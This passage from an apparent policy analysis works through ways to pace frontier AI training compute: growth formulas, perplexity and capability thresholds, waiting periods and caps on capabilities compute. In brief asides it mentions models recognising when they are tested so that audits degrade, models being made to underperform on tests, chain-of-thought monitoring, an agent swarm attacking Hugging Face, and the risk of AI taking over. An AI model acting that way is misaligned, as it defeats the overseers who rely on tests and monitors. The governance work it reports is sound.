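The formula would also give developers a strong reason to press reviewers to finish early and to limit what reviewers see. If reviewers cut the time for a 4x step from 18 months to 12, permitted growth rises from 2.5x to 4x a year, and after five years the largest permitted run is ten times as large as it would have been. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but thezvi finds that the companies haven't fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

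### Growth of the safety field

A limit could instead compare the safety work that larger models require with the work that researchers can do. Suppose the effort needed rises as compute to the power a, so that doubling compute multiplies the effort by 2^a. If safety output grows h-fold a year, the two stay in balance when g^a = h, which gives:

g = h^(1/a)

With a = 1, a training run twice as large needs twice the safety work, so compute can grow only as fast as safety output. With a = 0.5, a run four times as large needs twice the work.

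| Yearly growth in safety output (h) | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 2.4x | 1.56x | 1.25x | 1.12x |
| 1.5x | 5.1x | 2.25x | 1.5x | 1.22x |
| 2x | 16x | 4x | 2x | 1.41x |

Headcounts suggest that h is near the top row. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from his estimate of about 300 in 2022, which is growth of 1.26x a year. But headcount is a poor measure of output because it leaves out the compute researchers can use and counts a new graduate the same as someone with ten years of experience.

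Nobody appears to have measured *a*, and the growth limit depends heavily on it. At *h* = 1.25, the largest run after five years is 3 times the baseline if *a* is 1, and 87 times if *a* is 0.25.

Past growth gives a rough clue to the value of *a*. Frontier runs grew about 5x a year while the number of safety researchers grew 1.26x. If safety work had kept up over that period, *a* would be at most about 0.14, and a run ten times as large would need at most about 40% more safety work. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that risk prevention is falling behind must think that *a* is higher, or that headcount overstates the growth in useful work.

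The required effort may not follow a smooth curve. Some work, such as inventing a reliable way to detect deception, has to be done only once, but testing has to be repeated for every model. Old methods can also stop working. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of auditing models to keep degrading because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. A developer that lost its best auditing method would need a great deal of new research before its next run, even if that run were only slightly larger.

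### Why safety output is hard to forecast

Companies can raise safety output suddenly by reassigning staff. Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in late 2026 and is moving more than 100 others. Together, these moves are close to a normal year's growth for the whole field, based on McAleese's figure of 600 researchers, although some of the staff will do security work that he may not have counted. A regulator who had set the factor from the field's past growth would have missed this increase, and would also miss the decrease if a company moved its people back.

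AI itself could change the rate much more. METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If AI made the safety field progress 1.3 to 3 times as fast, h would rise from 1.25x to between 1.34x and 1.95x. With a = 1, the largest run permitted after five years would then be 4 to 28 times the baseline.

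Safety research may benefit less from AI than capabilities research does. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work can keep up with the full acceleration he thinks possible in pre-training. He suggests that a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training could begin as soon as 2027. OpenAI has already measured a steep acceleration in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation.

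Safety researchers also learn more from more capable models. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer almost endless material for learning how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

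If he is right, the growth in safety output depends partly on the growth in compute that it is supposed to limit. Suppose each researcher's productivity rises as compute to the power b. The balance then becomes:

g = h^(1/(a − b))

With h = 1.25, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the permitted factor rises from 1.25x to 1.56x. If b is as large as a, larger models help safety research as much as they add to its burden, and the formula gives no limit.

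The pace of safety research also counts against using the same growth factor every year. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that alignment research may achieve most when developers are closest to the dangerous capabilities, because researchers can then run the most relevant experiments and get the most help from AI. A slowdown should therefore maximise the useful time in that period. A constant factor instead spreads the delay evenly. At 2x a year, every tenfold increase in compute takes 3.3 years, whether or not researchers can learn much at that scale.

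Policymakers could allow fast growth at first and much slower growth later, but they would have to know when the critical period begins. felipecalerof concedes that nobody knows this and that the period probably begins gradually. Amodei's description of current models suggests that it has already begun.

### Pachocki's limits on prediction

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that doesn't depend on forecasting safety research. Developers would agree on a level of capability and promise not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He hopes a series of further limits will follow, each with its own conditions.

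In the terms of the review formula, Pachocki fixes the size of each step but not the number of steps a year. Developers could move past the limit once researchers reached the milestone, whether that took three months or five years.

He would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text or a piece of code. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, also called the cross-entropy loss, on data that it has kept out of training:

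loss = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, because e^−0.99 = 0.37.

OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal codebase, show which abilities appeared as the loss fell. The middle column is calculated from the loss in this way.

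| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but can't identify |

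Pachocki stresses that it was hard to predict which abilities would appear at which level, and says OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit just above 0.70 would follow naturally from his figures, but he named neither a first limit nor a date. Sam Altman calls the post the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

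Unlike a cap on FLOP, a limit on perplexity accounts for better algorithms. If a developer found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, a perplexity limit would still stop it at the same model quality, while a FLOP limit would let it go much further. But perplexity misses most of what happens after pre-training. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. A perplexity limit therefore leaves the same loophole as a FLOP limit that counts only pre-training.

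Pachocki himself lists other weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, a point that Microsoft's head of AI also makes in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. Limits set at equal intervals would then allow ever larger jumps in ability, so the intervals would have to shrink, and nobody could say by how much.

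Enforcement is also missing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman then proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, in a statement on 30 November. A company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of one level before moving to the next. They gave no numbers and, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), didn't explain government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

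### Amodei's capability thresholds

On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law covering frontier developers, the fifth of which is pacing. As UA.News describes it, a law could limit the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities, or prohibit them from training or deploying models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the prohibition. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that his essay doesn't suggest values for them.

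Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the company eventually wants to replace the compute threshold with a measure of capability, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. The threshold determines which developers the framework covers, but a limit on compute growth would also become less effective if dangerous models needed less compute.

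Capability thresholds are also closer to what advocates of pacing want to control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. A compute limit affects that timing only indirectly.

The disadvantage of capability thresholds is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, whereas they can calculate its training compute in advance. A law that blocks the training of models above such a threshold would therefore rely on forecasts of their abilities. It would also rely on tests, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping a compute limit as a backstop, so that a bad forecast or a faulty test couldn't let through a run a hundred times larger than the last. Amodei's preference for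 thresholds doesn't rule this out.

Amodei's critics mostly think his plan is too weak. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the disagreement is about China; otherwise it is about his confidence that companies can build AI safely, for which thezvi sees no adequate argument. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, calls for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one.

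Others doubt that Anthropic will support its own plan in Congress. The company had been promoting a draft bill that leaked in October 2026. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. It would also have overridden some state laws, while Amodei's essay says that federal law should let states go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight whatever its chief executive's essays propose.

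### The 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei's fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt.

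The wait is meant to keep people involved in a cycle that could otherwise speed up with each new model. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* explains that natural delays slow the race between developers as long as progress relies on more compute. If AI systems improved the software quickly enough, those delays would matter much less, and the wait would partly replace them.

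On its own, however, the wait permits a lot of growth. A 90-day wait allows four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. If each generation used twice the compute of the last, the largest run could grow 16x to 64x a year, far faster than developers can build data centres. Holding growth to 2.24x a year would limit each generation to 14% to 22% more compute than the last. Real generations take longer because training takes time, but a developer could begin training the next model during the wait, using older models to help with the research. It could also argue that a modest improvement wasn't "significantly" more capable and avoid the wait altogether.

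As an experiment, Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that the company may lengthen it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, calculates that if Anthropic were six generations from losing control of its models, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. By the same reasoning, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by a year to a year and a half. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and thinks the driver should stop.

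The closest thing in practice to a safety-based limit on compute is another voluntary step by Anthropic. The company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment first. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. At the historical growth rate of 5x a year, training runs grow 20% in six weeks. The company continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

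Outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The company also decides what counts as safety work during the 14 days, and its essay doesn't promise any record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks in its stock market prospectus a month earlier. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something, but the only evidence for the dates is the company's word.

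Better records could answer part of that objection. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in a database that auditors can check, mainly to enforce a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research. It argues that the same records could verify a waiting period. An auditor could look up which jobs used a new model in its first 60 days, but would still need an agreed line between capabilities and safety research to decide whether those jobs broke the rule.

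## A target date for a given scale

Negotiators could also choose a size of training run that nobody should reach before a certain year, then calculate the growth factor from that year and the gap between that size and today's largest run. People who want to slow AI usually want more years before it becomes dangerous, and of the six anchors, this one matches that goal most closely.

### Solving the formula for the factor

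Solved for g, the growth formula becomes:

g = (target size / baseline)^(1/years)

Suppose the target is 2e29 FLOP, which is 400 times the baseline of 5e26, or 2.6 OOMs above it. If the limit is set to reach the target in mid-2030, five years after the baseline, runs can grow by 0.52 OOM a year, or 3.3x. Postponing the target to mid-2035 spreads the same 2.6 OOMs over ten years and lowers the yearly limit to 1.8x. A date of mid-2040 lowers it to 1.5x.

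A wrong baseline matters less with this method than with a factor taken from the past trend or from chip prices, where a higher starting point raises every later limit in proportion. Here the end point is fixed, so a higher starting point lowers the factor instead. If the frontier run of September 2026 is 3e27 FLOP, as continued growth of 5x a year would imply, keeping the 2035 target gives a factor of 1.6x a year from that date, and the largest allowed run in mid-2035 is still 2e29 FLOP. A developer that rushes out a huge run before the rule starts therefore gains a lead for a few years but doesn't raise the final limit.

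### What developers could build by 2030

The figure of 2e29 FLOP comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Epoch combined chip factories' expansion plans, electricity providers' growth forecasts and other industry data, and concluded that training runs of this size would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. Epoch expected electric power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Developers would also have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

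*AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, again found that training compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It named three credible reasons the trend could break: a change in how society treats AI development (nervous investors or tight regulation, for example), a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Epoch's work on lead times suggests that each developer's total compute will grow more slowly, but Epoch thinks training runs could still grow 5x a year for another one to two years, because developers can shift a larger share of their chips to training.

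At 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP in early 2029. If growth had fallen to 2.4x a year, the rate that Epoch's figures suggest once runs stop getting longer, it would reach that size in spring 2032. A limit of 3.3x a year would therefore delay runs of that size by a little over a year in the first case and not at all in the second.

A determined government could move faster than that. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that spends 0.8% of American GDP each year (about $244 billion today), the share the Apollo programme took at its peak. After three years of spending at that rate, a 100-day run could use about 1.2e29 FLOP. If other countries had agreed to limit the growth of training runs to 1.5x a year, to delay 2e29 FLOP until 2040, the largest legal run in mid-2030 would use 3.7e27 FLOP. A government that had left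 the agreement in 2027, secretly or openly, could then train a model with about 30 times as much compute.

Epoch's figure also describes what companies can build, not what is dangerous. A negotiator who adopts it is in effect proposing that the world not repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 before a certain year. That goal is clear, but it needs a separate argument that this jump is the one to worry about.

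### Estimates of the compute that matters

Two well-known reports tried to estimate how much training compute an AI would need to transform the economy. The older is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It gives six estimates based on biology, called anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, or 32 years of life, which is about 1e24 operations if the brain performs about 1e15 a second. The highest is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history, which Cotra estimated at about 1e41 operations. Of the other four, one is based on the size of the human genome and three on the compute needed to train a network as large as the brain on tasks of different lengths.

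Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on this work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model simulates how spending, hardware and software would develop as AI does more of the work to improve AI. His central assumption was that an AI able to do any cognitive task would take about 1e36 FLOP to train with 2022 algorithms. AI that could do a fifth of those tasks would need several orders of magnitude less.

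The table shows what some of these targets would mean for a limit that starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

| Target | Date at 5x a year | Factor to reach it in mid-2035 | Factor to reach it in mid-2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 FLOP | spring 2027 | 1.35x | 1.2x |
| 2e29 FLOP | early 2029 | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 1e30 FLOP | spring 2030 | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 1e32 FLOP | early 2033 | 3.4x | 2.3x |
| 1e36 FLOP | autumn 2038 | 8.5x | 4.2x |
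| 1e41 FLOP | late 2045 | 27x | 9x |

A factor above 5x means the trend would not reach the target by that date anyway, so no limit is necessary. Over ten years, each additional order of magnitude in the target multiplies the factor by only 1.26, so small differences in the factor compound into large differences in the target. Two negotiators who propose 1.35x and 2.1x are disagreeing about whether the dangerous scale is 1e28 or 1e30.

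The estimates span so many orders of magnitude partly because they measure different things. Evolution had to produce the brain, while a child learns with a brain that already exists, and nobody knows which process neural network training resembles more. Neuroscientists also disagree by several orders of magnitude about how many operations a brain performs. The reports also assume the algorithms of a particular year, although the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve.

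Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as Cotra's lowest figure, her estimate for a human lifetime. She never considered that figure the most likely, because machine learning seemed much less efficient than a child's learning. But in 2022 she moved in that direction, changing her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

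Recent forecasters mostly predict a date for that milestone instead of a number of FLOP. The AI Futures Project calls it Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In August 2026, the group's members had median dates ranging from 2027 to 2030. If compute grew 5x a year, the largest run would reach about 1.25e28 FLOP by mid-2027 and 1.6e30 by mid-2030, so these dates imply a target between those two figures. Postponing that target to mid-2035 would mean limiting growth to between 1.4x and 2.2x a year.

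The forecasters' range is much narrower than the range of biological estimates and falls at the low end of it. It is also less independent than it looks, because the forecasters' dates already assume a certain growth in compute and a certain rate of improvement in methods, and a limit would change both.

### Stating the goal as a delay

Negotiators who can't agree on a scale might still agree on how much extra time they want. Suppose unrestricted growth of g0 a year would reach the dangerous scale in T years, and they want d years more. The scale is g0^T times the baseline, and the limited growth has to cover the same distance in T + d years, so:

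g = g0^(T/(T + d))

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If unrestricted growth of 5x a year would reach the critical scale in three years, a limit of 3.3x a year would delay it by one year, and a limit of 2.6x would delay it by two. The table gives the limits for other distances to the critical scale, also assuming unrestricted growth of 5x a year.

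| Years until the scale without a limit | 1 extra year | 2 extra years | 5 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 2 | 2.9x | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| 3 | 3.3x | 2.6x | 1.8x |
| 5 | 3.8x | 3.2x | 2.2x |

A one-year delay requires a much stricter limit if danger is near than if it is far off. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, would like development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A limit on compute growth alone would have to be 1.17x a year to achieve that. His plan allows faster compute growth because it also holds back software.

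The formula doesn't include a target in FLOP, but T implies one, and a wrong guess changes the delay. Under a limit of 3.3x a year, reaching any given scale takes a third longer than it would at 5x a year. If the dangerous scale is one year away instead of three, the limit delays it by four months, and if it is six years away, by two years. The delay is therefore shortest when the dangerous scale is closest, which is when people would most want more time.

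A wrong estimate of unrestricted growth also makes the expected delay wrong. If developers could manage only 2.4x a year, a run using 125 times the baseline compute would arrive after five and a half years instead of three, and a 3.3x limit would not delay it.

All this assumes that slower growth in compute slows the growth of abilities to the same degree. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. The paper tests part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The line was the same for both families, although their developers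 used different algorithms. The paper then combines the theory with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending to estimate how long a slowdown would delay AI of a given ability.

That is useful evidence, but it comes from comparing existing models well below the frontier. Growth may not slow in proportion under a government limit, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit leaves out.

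### How long one country can wait

If only one country adopts the limit, the number of extra years it can gain depends on how long other countries would take to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's AI models are four to eight months behind American ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. A limit in the US alone could therefore add at most a year or so. An international agreement could add several years and possibly decades.

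ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar view in more detail. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US. The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

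Besides distillation, Chinese companies can gain from following closely by buying the same training data a few months later at a much lower price, or by adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy. *ChinaTalk* therefore expects restrictions on American developers' inputs to shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

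For a delay of one year, the formula gives a yearly growth limit of 3.3x if the critical scale is three years away and 2.2x if it is one year away. An American government acting alone therefore has no reason to choose the much lower limits that a target of 2035 or 2040 would imply, unless it is willing to lose the lead or expects China to join.

### A cap on the share of compute

The compute-reallocation plan that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026 is one of the few proposals that derive a limit from a chosen delay. They propose that from January 2027 each frontier company use no more than 15% of its compute to make its AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

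Dean and Larsen apply the cap to all computing that improves capabilities, not just the largest training run, even if the work also helps safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and the company's use of its own AI systems to help with any of these. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, plus 2% to serve customers whose conversations it then uses for training. It uses 19% to serve other customers. When the company cuts the capabilities share to 20%, the share for customers rises to about half and the share for other research rises to 11%.

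To estimate the delay from such a restriction, the AI Futures Project, where Dean and Larsen work, uses a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. For its August proposals, the group ran the model with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters, once without any restriction and once with less compute for research, and compared the dates at which AI reached each level of ability. Dean and Larsen's one-year figure presumably comes from the same kind of comparison. If the restriction makes research N times slower over a period that would otherwise have lasted T years, the delay is:

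d = (N − 1) × T

A year's delay could mean that a six-month intelligence explosion runs at a third of its speed, or that a one-year explosion runs at half speed. The slowdown factor, N, is smaller than the factor by which compute is cut, because a company that has to give up three quarters of its research compute still keeps the models it has trained, and its researchers continue to find improvements.

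A simpler calculation gives a result of the same size. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute 4.4-fold. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of K a year, the cut puts its capabilities compute behind by:

log 4.4 / log K years

The delay is about 13 months at 4x a year, the recent growth in Anthropic's spending on compute. It is almost two years at 2.2x a year, Epoch's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's stock of compute. Compute is only one input to research, so the delay in capabilities is probably somewhat shorter.

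The calculation also shows why the proposal produces a share and not a growth factor. The cap makes capabilities compute drop once, then lets it grow as fast as the company's total. If total compute grows 2.2x a year, capabilities compute halves in the first year. Its average growth is 1.6x a year over five years and 1.9x over ten, so a negotiator could get a wide range of growth factors from the same cap by choosing the period. A yearly growth limit instead has little effect at first and more each year.

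A cap set as a share of a company's compute suits the problem Dean and Larsen have in mind. They expect the danger to come within a few years from AI that speeds up its own development, and experiments and AI researchers drive that process as much as the largest training run does. The cap doesn't limit the size of any single run. A fast-growing company could put its whole 15% into one model, which might soon be larger than any it had trained before. felipecalerof would instead set a hard limit on the total compute a company may use for research, which wouldn't rise when the company bought more chips.

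A cap of 15% needs good accounting. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute shares perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies classified as unrelated to capabilities. They admit that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, for example by using another firm's computers or relabeling capabilities research. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which would shorten the delay.

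Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs this accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The argument also applies to a yearly growth limit, since an inspector who can't see all of a company's chips can't be sure that its largest declared run was its largest run.

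### The August minimums and the waiting periods

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that governments require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities. The group assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share about 10%.

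Publication is meant to spare inspectors from telling safety research apart from capabilities research. A company that used the published share for capabilities work would pay for all the compute, while its competitors would get the results for free. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough not to cause concern even if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. The group would also forbid companies from training on customers' data, because the 70% could otherwise feed back into new models.

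The August proposal would adjust the shares as regulators measured how fast AI was improving. Its advantage over the formulas in this section is that it doesn't rely on a single estimate of the delay. However, it requires good measurements, and companies could make their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this.

Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model for research is another way to gain time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates the wait using the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström had estimated 84 days for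 a 14-day wait and about a year for a 60-day wait by adding one full wait for each generation of models. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would give much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had in mind.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as about as good as delays in using the newest models for research, or slightly better. A cap slows research at once, while a delay has its largest effect later, when the newest models would otherwise do most of the research. They would prefer to combine the two policies, but would push for whichever is more feasible if governments will accept only one.

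### Knowing the scale and using the time

A target date makes sense only if there is some scale of training at which AI becomes much more dangerous. Amodei's own example, the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face, doesn't fit this assumption well, because how many copies a company runs and how it trains them after pre-training may matter as much as the FLOP in the largest run. If risk instead rises gradually with scale, a growth limit still delays every level of risk, but the choice of target scale is arbitrary.

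If there is a dangerous threshold, regulators have to know it in advance. Suppose they limit growth to 1.8x so that runs reach 2e29 FLOP in mid-2035, but the threshold is really 2e28. Runs would pass it in the summer of 2031, almost four years early. Regulators could guard against this by choosing the low end of the plausible range, but with Cotra's range that would mean banning models that already exist. They would have to use judgment, not a formula, to decide how much of the range to take seriously.

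The value of the time gained also depends on what people do with it, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023. In one small example, Anthropic used the delay of its next training run to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. That is real work, but it's hard to say how much of it would have happened anyway, and the number of fixes is little evidence of whether researchers understand their models better.

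Dean and Larsen think even a full year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to negotiate a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On their view, a target date should allow enough time for diplomats as well as researchers.

It also matters when the extra time comes. The AI Futures Project objects to its own constant shares because most of the added time comes while AI is still relatively weak and can help less with safety research. A constant growth factor has the same problem. If runs growing 5x a year would reach the dangerous scale in three years and negotiators want to add two years, the 2.6x limit would put less than half of the added time into the last tenfold increase before that scale. Negotiators could instead let runs grow 5x a year for about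 19 months and then limit growth to just under 2x a year. Runs would still take five years to reach the dangerous scale, but all the added time would fall in the last tenfold increase.

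## Algorithmic progress and the permitted factor

A limit that keeps training runs below 2e29 FLOP until 2035 delays AI progress less than it seems to, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Each anchor's factor therefore allows different growth depending on whether it applies to FLOP or to effective compute, which counts those savings. The two growth factors differ by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of that gain range from about 2x to 60x.

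### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. If that run shrinks from 1e25 to 2e24 FLOP in a year, efficiency has risen 5x. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early study of this kind, which found that matching the 2012 network AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019. The measured gain depends heavily on the level chosen. It looks small at an easy level, because early methods can reach it with a bit more compute, and much larger at a hard level, which early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach.

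Other researchers fit one statistical model to many AI models at once. Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better pre-training methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly this interval, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists 1.5x to 64x for the same study after a recalculation on updated data.

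In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced single benchmarks with an index of general capability. Their equation is:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same methods, so any difference in capability comes from compute. Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model, and the yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a gain of about 6x. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used to find k. Llama 2 alone gives 4x and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

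The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median across ability levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. The author's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic noted that the detailed results ranged from about 1x to more than 19,000x a year, and attributed the high estimates to two wasteful training runs, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both runs and got estimates of 16x and 44x, and the critic conceded the point. The critic still thought the method too generous, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but forecast a 13-fold saving over the following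 year.

### Which estimate a limit on the largest runs needs

MIRI measured catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an old achievement falls. A limit on the largest runs is meant to slow improvement in the best models, so it should be based on how quickly compute efficiency improves in record-setting runs.

Catch-up is probably faster, partly because of distillation. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can't take a developer beyond the strongest model that already exists.

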